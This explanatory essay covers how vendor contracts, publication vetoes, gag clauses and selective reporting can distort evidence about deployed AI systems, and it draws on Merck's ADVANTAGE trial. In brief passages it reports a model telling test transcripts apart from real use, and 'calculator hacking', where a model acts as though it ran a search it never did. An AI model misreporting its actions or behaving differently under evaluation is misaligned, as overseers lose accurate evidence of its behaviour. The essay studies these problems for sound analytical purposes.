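# How Commercial Arrangements Can Corrupt Evidence About the Safety of Deployed AI Systems

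## Deployment evidence and the commercial arrangements behind it

Deployment evidence is data or testimony about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves in real use rather than in laboratory tests. It includes conversation logs, records of crashes and complaints, field studies in hospitals or schools, and customers' accounts of products they have installed. Companies cite such evidence when they claim that a system is safe or reliable. Much of it arises under commercial arrangements in which the company that makes or sells the system (the vendor) has a contract with the people who use it, has paid for the study, or has chosen who may try the product first. These arrangements can distort the evidence even when everyone involved tells the truth. Medicine has a longer record of the problem, including "seeding trials", which are presented as research but run mainly to get the participating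 doctors to adopt a drug.

### Why laboratory tests are not enough

Developers now routinely test AI systems before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call these tests valuable but limited. A controlled environment leaves out most of the ways people will use a system, and a system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

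OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a detailed comparison of tests with real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). One of the company's models judged whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The cues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

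The same researchers then tried a more realistic method. They took the opening turns of real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. But their forecast was far too low for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and only data from real use showed that the actual rate was 35.2.

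Laboratory tests are still useful, especially for rare and severe failures, because a sample of one million conversations will probably miss something that happens once in ten million. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies mostly collect logs and incident reports for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator, and that a count of incidents is not yet a measure of risk. Measuring risk requires dividing that count by exposure data, meaning the amount of use, such as miles, patients or conversations. For example, twelve harmful replies are a rate of one in 500 if there were 6,000 messages, but one in 500,000 if there were 6 million.

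Several groups rely on such figures. Buyers need to know whether a product will work with their own staff and customers. Regulators have to decide whether to restrict it, and insurers have to price the harm it might do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new and poorly characterised. People who write safety arguments also depend on deployment evidence. A safety argument, or safety case, sets out claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, and supporting a claim such as "staff catch the system's errors in time" requires observations of real staff. Most of these groups cannot make the observations themselves.

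### Who holds the records

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides the information an evaluator needs into two kinds. "Upstream" information concerns how the developer built and tested the system. "Downstream" information concerns what happens in use, including operational logs, complaints, incident records and the way staff supervise the system. The organisations that deploy and use the system hold most of the downstream information, and often nobody collects it. The monitoring tools described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such as screening inputs, filtering outputs and logging abnormal activity, also belong to whoever runs the system. The first record of a failure therefore tends to be made inside an organisation with a stake in the product.

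A vendor that runs the system on its own servers has the logs and knows the total volume of use. When a customer runs the system, the contract may determine who can see which data, and some customers depend on the vendor even for records of their own operations. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on its software supplier for data and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records. Vendors can also lack information. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers do not know how people use their models unless the company deploying them monitors that use and passes the information back.

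Voluntary disclosure fills little of the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they make public and found that the use and impact of their models after release were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its indicators and its set of companies between those years, so the low 2025 score is more informative than the size of the fall.

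### Four arrangements

Outsiders usually need the cooperation of someone who holds deployment evidence to get it. Four kinds of arrangement determine much of the evidence that then reaches the public.

In a *vendor contract*, the customer pays the vendor for a system, often with support and updates. The contract may also settle who owns the logs and whether the customer may share them, and it may contain a gag clause, which bars the customer from speaking publicly about the product's faults. Besides revenue, the vendor can gain data about how the system is used and some control over what the customer reveals. In other cases, the vendor pays an outside firm to test its product and gets a report with that firm's name on it. The firm has a reason to be lenient because it hopes to be hired again.

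A *partner case study* is an account of a deployment published by the vendor, its customer, or both together. The customer contributes its name, its figures and some staff time, and in return may get publicity, engineering help or a better price. The vendor gets testimony from a real user, which it can choose after seeing how each customer's deployment went.

Under an *early-access agreement*, selected users or evaluators get a system before others do. They give feedback and bug reports, and commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share specified information. The vendor learns about faults while it can still fix them cheaply. It can also influence who publishes the first impressions of the product, and when.

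The simplest exchange is a *sponsored endorsement*, in which a person or organisation publicly recommends the product in return for money, free use or some other benefit from the sponsor. "Sponsor" here means whoever pays for a piece of evidence or supplies the product, data or staff for it. The vendor benefits from the endorser's reputation, most of all when readers cannot judge the product themselves.

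These arrangements overlap. A hospital might get a system early under an NDA, sign a purchase contract a year later, and then appear in a case study while its chief physician speaks at the vendor's conference.

### Five routes from arrangement to distortion

A commercial arrangement affects the evidence only through particular decisions. The table sorts these decisions into five routes, with examples from a fictional vendor whose tool drafts clinics' replies to patients.

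| Route | How it distorts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sites and users | Results come from places or people likelier than average to do well with the system. | The vendor pilots the tool in three clinics where a senior nurse already checks every outgoing message. |
| Choice of measures | Researchers count what the product does well and leave its likeliest failures uncounted. | The researchers report the minutes saved per message but never count replies that gave patients wrong advice. |
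| Control of data | The holder of the logs and exposure data determines which questions anyone else can answer. | The vendor hands a university team every complaint but withholds the number of messages, so the team cannot calculate a rate. |
| Power over publication | Unfavourable findings appear late, in softened form, or never. | A clinic finds that the tool overlooks drug allergies, and the vendor invokes a contract term to stop the paper. |
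| Presentation | True findings appear in words or in an order that suggests more than they support. | The vendor's brochure announces "no patient harmed" and leaves to a footnote that the pilot lasted nine days. |

Kalkar and colleagues give a similar list for the companies that build the most advanced models. They say these companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. The table omits payment because payment is part of the commercial arrangement itself. It gives people a reason to distort the evidence, and the decisions in the table are the ways they can do so.

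The first route covers when reviews happen as well as where. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a company that can choose whether to be reviewed may be more willing to commission a review when it expects a good result. Even if every review were honest, the series would then overrepresent the company's better months. A publication veto, which is a contractual right to stop findings from appearing, can suppress evidence even if nobody uses it, because a researcher who knows of the veto may not begin the study most likely to provoke it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant access to non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

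### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

Disputes about vendor-linked evidence often run together three things that call for different proof.

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge one matter, such as whether a system is safe, also has an interest that could sway the judgement, such as a fee. A contract or payment record is enough to establish the conflict, whether or not the interest affects the judgement. A conflict can also exist without a vendor being involved. Kalkar and Chowdhury, who work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund for independent evaluation. Their own field would grow if legislators took the advice, which is worth knowing but does not make their analysis wrong.

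Bias is a systematic departure of the evidence from the truth in one direction. It can occur without a conflict of interest, for instance when only well-run clinics happen to have usable logs, and a conflict of interest may produce no bias. Researchers can seldom tell from a single study whether a conflict has biased the results, and they usually have to compare many studies or repeat one under different conditions. Bias can also arise without anyone being aware of it. Kalkar and colleagues draw on research into forensic science to argue that conflicting interests can influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, without conscious intent.

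Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing patients or deleting incidents to mislead a buyer. Proving it requires showing what the person knew and intended, which is much harder than pointing to a contract.

An arrangement can therefore mislead buyers without anyone making a false statement. Suppose the vendor accurately reports that the three clinics in the invented pilot saw no harmful replies. A buyer with no senior nurse to spare reads the report and expects the same result. The buyer is misled by assuming that the three clinics resemble other clinics, which the vendor never claimed and may not have considered. Checking the report for lies would not reveal this problem, and finding none would not make the evidence more representative.

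### Why the arrangements exist

Most of these arrangements have ordinary, defensible purposes, and banning them would eliminate a good deal of evidence along with the distortion. Evaluation requires money, computing power and expert time. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies that profit from the risk should pay for evaluation, rather than users or taxpayers, but they object to companies choosing the evaluator.

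Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. Criminals could use a full description of a system's safeguards to get around them, and competitors could copy training methods. Charnock and colleagues accept NDAs, company-managed laptops and limits on taking copies away as reasonable conditions for letting outsiders see such material. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises of privacy to business customers may also block sharing. These reasons don't justify suppressing an unfavourable conclusion, but they do mean that an NDA alone is weak evidence that anyone has something to hide.

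Some evidence exists only because developers give outsiders access to unreleased systems. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

### Access against independence

The same access creates the hardest problem in the subject. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements may draw on extensive inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may have no conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Lin and colleagues describe how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, could compare its crash rate over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers because it knew its own mileage. Public crash databases could not have supported the comparison, so a study that excluded Waymo would have lacked the mileage needed to calculate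 its crash rate.

Outside evaluators give up some independence to get inside access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an evaluation as independent if evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They argue that evaluators who rely on a provider's free computing credits face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if no one asks them to. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing and model access they needed were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and the researchers concede that the link between control and independence follows partly from their definitions. Charnock and colleagues expect similar pressure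 on evaluators who work inside AI companies, who have an incentive to soften what they write if they depend on the company for their next assignment or grow close to its staff.

Williams and colleagues offer a rare measurement of how much accuracy an evaluator loses without access to a company's private data. They repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private logs. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outsider with no contract can therefore get a rough but useful estimate for chat systems, although the researchers do not claim the same for systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. But they needed OpenAI's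 own records to find out how well the public data worked.

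## Theory: how true reports can add up to a false picture

Anyone who chooses which results to publish can mislead readers without altering any of the results. How wrong readers will be depends on how many results there were to choose from, which they usually don't know. The three calculations below use invented numbers, and every published report in them is accurate.

### Featuring the best sites

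Suppose 40 hospitals use a tool that flags a disease on X-ray images. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, averages 60 per cent across the hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the hospitals fall between 50 and 70 per cent.

In a group of 40, the best hospital will on average be about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the next four about 1.75, 1.51, 1.34 and 1.20 above it. That puts the top five at roughly 81.6, 77.5, 75.1, 73.4 and 72.0 per cent, which average 76 per cent. Five hospitals picked at random would average 60 per cent, give or take about 4 points. A buyer who reads a brochure about the top five will expect the tool to miss 24 of every 100 patients with the disease, but at a typical hospital it misses 40.

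Even at the featured hospitals, some of the 16-point gap would disappear if the measurement were repeated. If each hospital measured sensitivity on 100 patients with the disease, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. The top five would then have ranked highest partly by luck, and they would average about 72 per cent on the repeat measurement.

### Vetoing the bad pilots

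Suppose a buyer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system passes a pilot 90 per cent of the time. An unsafe one passes 50 per cent of the time, because a short pilot often misses the fault. If the vendor runs one pilot and must publish the result whatever it is, a pass raises the buyer's estimate that the system is safe to 64 per cent. This figure comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. With even starting odds, the rule divides the chance that a safe system passes by the sum of that chance and the chance that an unsafe one passes, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5).

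A vendor with a publication veto can instead run three pilots in secret and show the buyer one that passed. The buyer then learns only that at least one of the three passed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 for a safe system and 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 for an unsafe one. The buyer's belief that the system is safe should therefore rise only to 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.875), or 53 per cent. But the report may be identical to one from a single pilot, and a buyer who does not know about the other pilots will put the probability at 64 per cent.

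| What the buyer knows | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only pilot passed, and the vendor had to publish it | 0.900 | 0.500 | 64% |
| At least one of three secret pilots passed | 0.999 | 0.875 | 53% |
| All three pilots passed | 0.729 | 0.125 | 85% |
| Exactly two of the three passed | 0.243 | 0.375 | 39% |
| Exactly one of the three passed | 0.027 | 0.375 | 7% |

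The last three rows show how much confidence a full record would support. One good pilot could come from a system that warrants 85 per cent confidence or one that warrants 7 per cent.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes outside researchers in the buyer's position. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on interventions that failed. They suspect that earlier attempts did fail, but they cannot check without the company's internal records.

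AI developers have also mostly kept open the option of suppressing outside evaluators' reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies in which 12 developers set out how they will manage severe risks. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Readers therefore can't rule out that a developer has suppressed a report, though the scores are not evidence that any of them has.

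### Silencing incidents

A clean safety record depends on how many people were free to report a problem. If incidents occur at a rate of *p* per use, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, because any higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For 10,000 uses without an incident, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

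Gag clauses and NDAs can keep incidents from becoming public. If the true incident rate is *p* but only a share *r* of incidents is reported, reported incidents occur at a rate of *rp*, and the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*rn*). With *r* = 0.2, the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000. An operator planning a million uses a year would have to allow for as many as 1,500 incidents instead of 300.

Underreporting also makes a public record with no incidents much more likely. At a true rate of one incident in 1,000 uses, a system would cause about ten incidents in 10,000 uses. The chance that none would appear in the public record is about one in 22,000 if every incident is reported, but about 14 per cent if only one in five is.

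The formula assumes that every incident has the same chance of becoming public, but a gag clause hides every incident at the customer it binds. If the customers who may speak account for 2,000 of the 10,000 uses, the bound for those customers is still 3 in 2,000. But their record is no evidence about the silenced customers, who may use the system quite differently. Readers also rarely know *r*, but they can calculate how low it would have to be to overturn the vendor's claim.

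### Industrial selection

A company can also shift a whole body of research by choosing which researchers to fund, without choosing among their results. The philosophers Holman and Bruner called this "industrial selection" in 2017, and Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner explain how it works in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). Researchers already differ in their methods and questions, often for good reasons, and some methods tend to give results that suit the company better. The company funds the people who already use those methods and doesn't interfere with their work. With the extra money they publish more, run larger studies and train students who go on to produce similar results.

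Holman and Bruner give the example of a class of heart drugs. Researchers funded by the drug industry measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which they took as a stand-in for preventing heart failure, and found the drugs highly successful. Other researchers counted deaths and later showed that the drugs substantially increased them.

Funding alone can make the published evidence more favourable to a product. Suppose ten laboratories use a method that favours the product in 80 per cent of studies, and ten use a method that favours it in 30 per cent. If each laboratory publishes two studies a year, 22 of the 40 studies, or 55 per cent, are favourable. If a sponsor then pays for the first ten to publish six studies a year each, 54 of 80 studies, or 68 per cent, are favourable, although no laboratory has changed its method and no one has withheld a result.

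The choice of statistical standard can tilt results, just as the choice of outcome can. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studies of Facebook by researchers at its owner, Meta, and their collaborators. When the company's researchers measured benefits to well-being, they accepted *p*-values below 0.1, where a *p*-value is the chance of a result at least that large if there were no real effect. Collaborative studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of comparisons. One of them found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The *p*-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. The correction is good practice, but the same finding would have counted as an effect under the looser standard used for benefits.

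Some evidence suggests that company support is concentrated in the way industrial selection requires. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. Nearly half had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had such ties. When the researchers added up each author's years of funding from or collaboration with each company, the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. This is what one would expect if companies were selecting researchers for their topics. However, companies may instead be backing the most capable people, and the researchers say they cannot definitively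 show that funding is redirecting attention.

### Selective sharing

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test whether a company could mislead policymakers without funding any research. They based it on the tobacco industry, which publicised genuine independent studies that happened to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. They call this "selective sharing".

Scientists in the model compare two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time, and action B succeeds slightly more often, though the scientists don't know that at the start. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and all the scientists use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of linked colleagues. Policymakers begin sceptical of B and run no tests. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes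 on only those that make A look better.

When B succeeds 55 per cent of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26 per cent of studies will show B succeeding less than half the time. A community of 20 scientists all testing B therefore produces about five misleading studies per round, all real and competently done. Under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

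The propagandist did best when B's advantage was small, when studies were small, and when policymakers listened to few scientists. Hiring more scientists often made matters worse, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from but didn't help policymakers who still listened to the same few. Larger studies helped a great deal. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than 0.1% of studies would favour the wrong action.

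Weatherall and colleagues also gave the propagandist a research budget and let it publish only the results it liked. Its best strategy was to split the budget into the smallest possible studies. With a budget of 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each. If B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, it would fail in about 450 of these studies, and by publishing only those the propagandist could make it look as though B never worked. A vendor that runs many short pilots has a similar opportunity to select results, whatever its reason for keeping them short.

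Selective reporting can do harm in the model even when nobody intends it. In another version, a well-meaning journalist replaced the propagandist and reported one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but under many settings they did so much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that policymakers treat the propagandist's studies as an ordinary sample and never ask why they are hearing about these studies and not others. Policymakers can also count a study twice, once from the scientist who ran it and once from the propagandist. When the researchers removed this double counting, the propagandist became less effective, but the results were broadly similar. The researchers suggest that policymakers could allow for filtered evidence when updating their beliefs, but did not model this.

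### Strategic sample selection

Economists have studied evaluators who do expect manipulation. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) analyses a researcher who wants an evaluator to approve a treatment and has private information about the people in the trial. The evaluator cannot see this information but knows that the researcher may use it. The researcher can recruit the people the treatment is likely to help most, assign the treatment based on how people would fare without it, or report only some outcomes.

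A vendor choosing pilot sites often has information of this kind before any results exist, such as which hospitals have experienced staff or good image quality. Suppose its guesses about the same 40 hospitals correlate at 0.5 with their actual sensitivity. The five it expected to do best would have an average sensitivity of about 68 per cent. Reporting only those five would exaggerate sensitivity half as much as picking the best five after seeing the results.

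Di Tillio and colleagues found that manipulation does not always hurt the evaluator. In their example, when wrongly accepting a treatment is harmful enough to the evaluator, the evaluator is worse off if the researcher selects the participants or the outcomes, but better off if the researcher manipulates who gets the treatment. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, notes that a later paper by Di Tillio and the same colleagues (2021) gives conditions under which an evaluator does better when an informant chooses the data.

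In the pilot example, a selected result can be more useful to some buyers than a compulsory one. Suppose the buyer knows that the vendor will run three pilots and show the best one. If the best one failed, all three failed, and the buyer's belief that the system is safe drops below 1 per cent. A single compulsory pilot that failed would lower it only to 17 per cent. A buyer who would install the system unless belief fell below 10 per cent therefore learns more from the selected pilot, because only a failure there would change the decision. A buyer who needs 60 per cent confidence does worse with the selected pilot, because a pass gives only 53 per cent. Most hospitals would presumably want more than 10 per cent confidence before trusting a system with patients.

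These results assume that evaluators draw the right inference, and people often don't. A 2023 paper with the same main title, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a simplified version of the model in an experiment with volunteers. Those playing researchers received private information about one of two sites and chose which site to use for the trial. They behaved largely as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

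### The unraveling argument

Economists have a strong argument, called "unraveling", that hiding bad results should bring no benefit. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe it as the best-known theory of quality disclosure.

Suppose the sensitivities of many competing tools are spread evenly from 40 to 80 per cent, and each vendor knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that silent vendors have average tools, at 60 per cent, every vendor above 60 has a reason to publish. The remaining silent vendors then average 50 per cent, so those above 50 publish too. The average among the silent falls to 45, then to 42.5, and so on, until every vendor except the worst has a reason to publish. Buyers can then assume that a silent vendor has the worst tool, and no law is needed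 to force disclosure.

By the same reasoning, the three pilots would not mislead a buyer who knew that the vendor had run three and could publish them all. A buyer who saw only one pass would infer that the other two had failed, and the buyer's belief would fall to 7 per cent. A vendor with three passes would therefore show all three.

Dranove and Jin list the conditions the argument needs. Among other things, quality must run along a single scale, sellers must know the quality of their own products, disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must know the range of quality on offer and draw sensible conclusions from a seller's silence. Several of these conditions often fail for deployed AI.

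Buyers often do not know how much evidence a vendor has. This matters because, as Gao shows, it is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete. If the audience knows how much data the sender holds, attempts to mislead fail. Otherwise, a sender with plenty of data can leave out the discouraging part and imitate a sender with less data and a better product.

Suppose half of all vendors ran one pilot and half ran three, and buyers cannot tell which. A vendor with three passes will show all three, and buyers will be 85 per cent confident that its system is safe. A vendor with two passes and a failure will show only one pass, because showing two would reveal that it had run a third pilot and failed it. A vendor with one pass and two failures will also show only the pass. Buyers who understand these incentives should put the chance that a system with a single published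 pass is safe at 48 per cent. The vendor with two hidden failures gains, since its full record supports only 7 per cent. Even when buyers are this sceptical, an honest vendor that ran one pilot and published the pass loses, since its evidence supports 64 per cent.

A vendor may also be silent because it has not looked for problems, or because its customers have not shared their records with it. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that a seller required to disclose everything it learns may choose to learn less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects.

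Concerns about privacy and competition can also discourage disclosure. When they do, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose, according to the models that Dranove and Jin review. The sellers below it offer respectable products as well as poor ones, so buyers cannot treat silence as proof that a system is dangerous.

AI quality also has more than one dimension. A system can save time and give accurate answers to most people, yet still fail badly for a particular group of patients. A vendor that publishes only its system's strengths does not appear to be withholding anything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer needs to wonder which other charts the salesman could have shown.

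Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback. Hospitals and schools seldom get such feedback about AI systems, because they buy them infrequently and may never learn what a vendor withheld.

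Unraveling also depends on people being free to speak, which contracts can prevent. A customer under a gag clause will be silent whether the product works well or badly. Buyers could treat the clause itself as a warning sign, but only if some vendors don't use one. By the logic of unraveling, the AI developer most confident in its safety should be the first to promise not to interfere with outside reports, and the others should follow to avoid suspicion. None of the 12 developers reviewed in 2025 had made that promise in its safety framework. Some individual contracts may contain it, but buyers can reward developers for it only if they can see those contracts.

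Independent testers don't necessarily solve the problem, because a vendor can choose among them. Suppose three honest testers each make errors with a standard deviation of 5 points and no bias in either direction. The highest of their three scores will on average exceed the true score by about 4 points. More generally, Dranove and Jin report that shopping for certificates and disclosing selectively can bias published ratings even if every rating agency is unbiased. The same arithmetic applies when a developer privately tries several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the best score.

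### What models can and cannot show

These models show that selection alone can mislead. They also show that selection is more dangerous when studies are small, when real differences are small, and when buyers do not know how many results exist.

These models do not establish that any particular company has used the strategy they describe, or how large its effect is in practice. Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model shows more than a bare possibility, because historians have documented the tobacco industry using the same strategy. But they accept that modelling alone cannot prove that the strategy caused the long delay in regulating tobacco. Making the same argument about deployed AI requires evidence about what AI companies have done.

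The models also make different assumptions about the audience. The policymakers in the tobacco model never suspect selection, while the buyers in the unraveling argument fully account for it. Participants in the experiments fell in between, but volunteers playing a short game may not respond the way a regulator with investigators or a hospital without them would.

These calculations depend on inputs that outsiders usually lack, such as the number of deployments. If a vendor has deployed its tool at just five hospitals, a case study of all five involves no selection, and an average of 76 per cent would fairly summarise the tool's record so far. A vendor with 500 hospitals, the same average of 60 per cent and the same spread as before could feature five that average about 86 per cent.

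## Company documents on drug trials run for marketing

In medicine, some of the evidence of what companies intended came from internal trial documents that lawsuits forced them to hand over. The better documented case is ADVANTAGE, a trial that the American company Merck began in 1999 as it prepared to launch the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib). *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) used Merck's correspondence, reports and presentations to argue that the trial looked like science but mainly served marketing.

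### How Merck ran ADVANTAGE

ADVANTAGE had the design of a conventional trial. Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older and cheaper painkiller, in people with osteoarthritis. According to MM+M, a trade publication on medical marketing, 600 investigators randomly assigned 2,785 patients to Vioxx and 2,772 to naproxen. The patients were treated for 12 weeks without knowing which drug they were getting. The main outcome was the share of patients who stopped treatment because of stomach or bowel side effects.

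The trial was unusual in how many doctors it involved. Merck aimed for six patients per doctor and ended up with about nine. Sox and Rennie (2008), in *Seeding Trials*, argue that a few large medical centres can answer such a question much more efficiently. Sox edited *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which published the trial's results in 2003 and the analysis by Hill and colleagues in 2008.

A trial involving 600 doctors, though, is better for selling a drug than one run at a few medical centres. Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, reproduces part of a document in which Merck staff nominated marketing employees for an award for their work on the trial. They listed its objectives as getting a "key physician group" to try the product, to "accelerate uptake", and gathering data important to those customers. Merck's earlier trials of Vioxx had focused on specialists, but primary care doctors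 wrote about 60 per cent of prescriptions in this market. A Merck slide listed the marketing department's tasks as designing the protocol, overseeing the trial, selecting the sites, running the investigators' meetings, managing the contract research company, analysing the data and preparing publications.

Merck told the doctors, patients and ethics boards that the trial would measure gastrointestinal safety, but did not tell them about its marketing objectives or the marketing division's role. In *Bad seed?* (2008), a news report for members of ethics boards, Hill says that patients would have made different choices about taking part if they had known. They accepted the medical risks believing that the trial's purpose was to advance medicine.

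Once Vioxx was on sale, Merck tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for it and for a competing drug, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the analysis. The staff who wrote the award nomination reported that, six months after the launch, primary care doctors from the trial were prescribing significantly more Vioxx than a comparison group. Merck had not picked the doctors at random, so they may have favored the drug from the start. Even so, Merck did not need to track prescriptions to study how the drug affects the stomach.

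### The published result and the cardiac data

Vioxx did better on the main outcome, with 5.9 per cent of patients stopping treatment because of gastrointestinal side effects, against 8.1 per cent in the naproxen group. Shaughnessy (2004), in *Low-Dose Rofecoxib vs. High-Dose Naproxen*, puts this at one additional dropout for every 46 patients who took naproxen instead of Vioxx. Shaughnessy also objects that Merck compared a low, painkilling dose of Vioxx with a high, anti-inflammatory dose of naproxen, and says the trial would have been much more useful with half as much naproxen. Even if the reported difference is accurate, it may be of little use to doctors treating patients who could manage on the lower dose of naproxen.

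The first author of the 2003 paper was Jeffrey Lisse, a rheumatologist at the University of Arizona. He later told the *New York Times* that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft of the paper, and approached him only after the trial ended. He had no role in collecting or analysing the data, according to Health Imaging's *Vioxx ADVANTAGE trial revealed as a marketing scheme; docs prepped for media*.

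The paper reported five heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and one among those taking naproxen, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did not mention the cardiac deaths of a 73-year-old woman and two other participants, according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, which summarises a 2005 *New York Times* investigation. A senior Merck scientist had concluded that Vioxx probably caused the woman's death. In e-mails, a vice-president for clinical research asked for that judgement to be changed "so that we don't raise concerns", and Merck later gave the cause of death as unknown. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, when Lisse was asked about the woman's death, he said he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me".

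By a rough calculation, the three deaths could have made the difference between the drugs statistically significant. If the two drugs were equally risky, six heart attacks would split five to one or more unevenly about 22 per cent of the time. If all three people who died had been taking Vioxx, adding them would make the split eight to one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

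Merck's lawyer, Theodore Mayer, said the company had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all its trial data and that the e-mails were part of a legitimate scientific debate about the cause of the woman's death. The cause of a single death is often uncertain, so the disagreement may well have been real. But giving the data to the FDA did not help doctors who had only the journal article. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of its cardiovascular risks. The documents do not show that the marketing purpose led to the omissions, since a company can also leave deaths out of its report of a trial designed for scientific reasons.

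### Merck's defence

In *Bad seed?*, Jonathan Edelman, speaking for Merck's research laboratories, rejected the analysis by Hill and colleagues almost point by point. He said that when Merck conceived the ADVANTAGE trial in 1998, nobody had settled whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Another Merck trial, VIGOR, measured serious harm such as ulcers and bleeding. ADVANTAGE, he said, was meant to compare Vioxx with a commonly used painkiller in ordinary primary care.

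The timing supports him to some extent. Both trials were running in 1999, so Merck planned ADVANTAGE before it had the results of VIGOR, the trial of more than 8,000 patients that critics said made ADVANTAGE redundant. Science-Based Medicine, though harshly critical of Merck, also accepts that trials in community practices can show how a drug performs outside specialist centres. Hill answers that Merck had already studied how well patients tolerated Vioxx, and that VIGOR probably had the better design. The FDA had also required VIGOR, not ADVANTAGE, before Merck could claim better gastrointestinal safety on the label. ADVANTAGE could therefore add something, but apparently not much.

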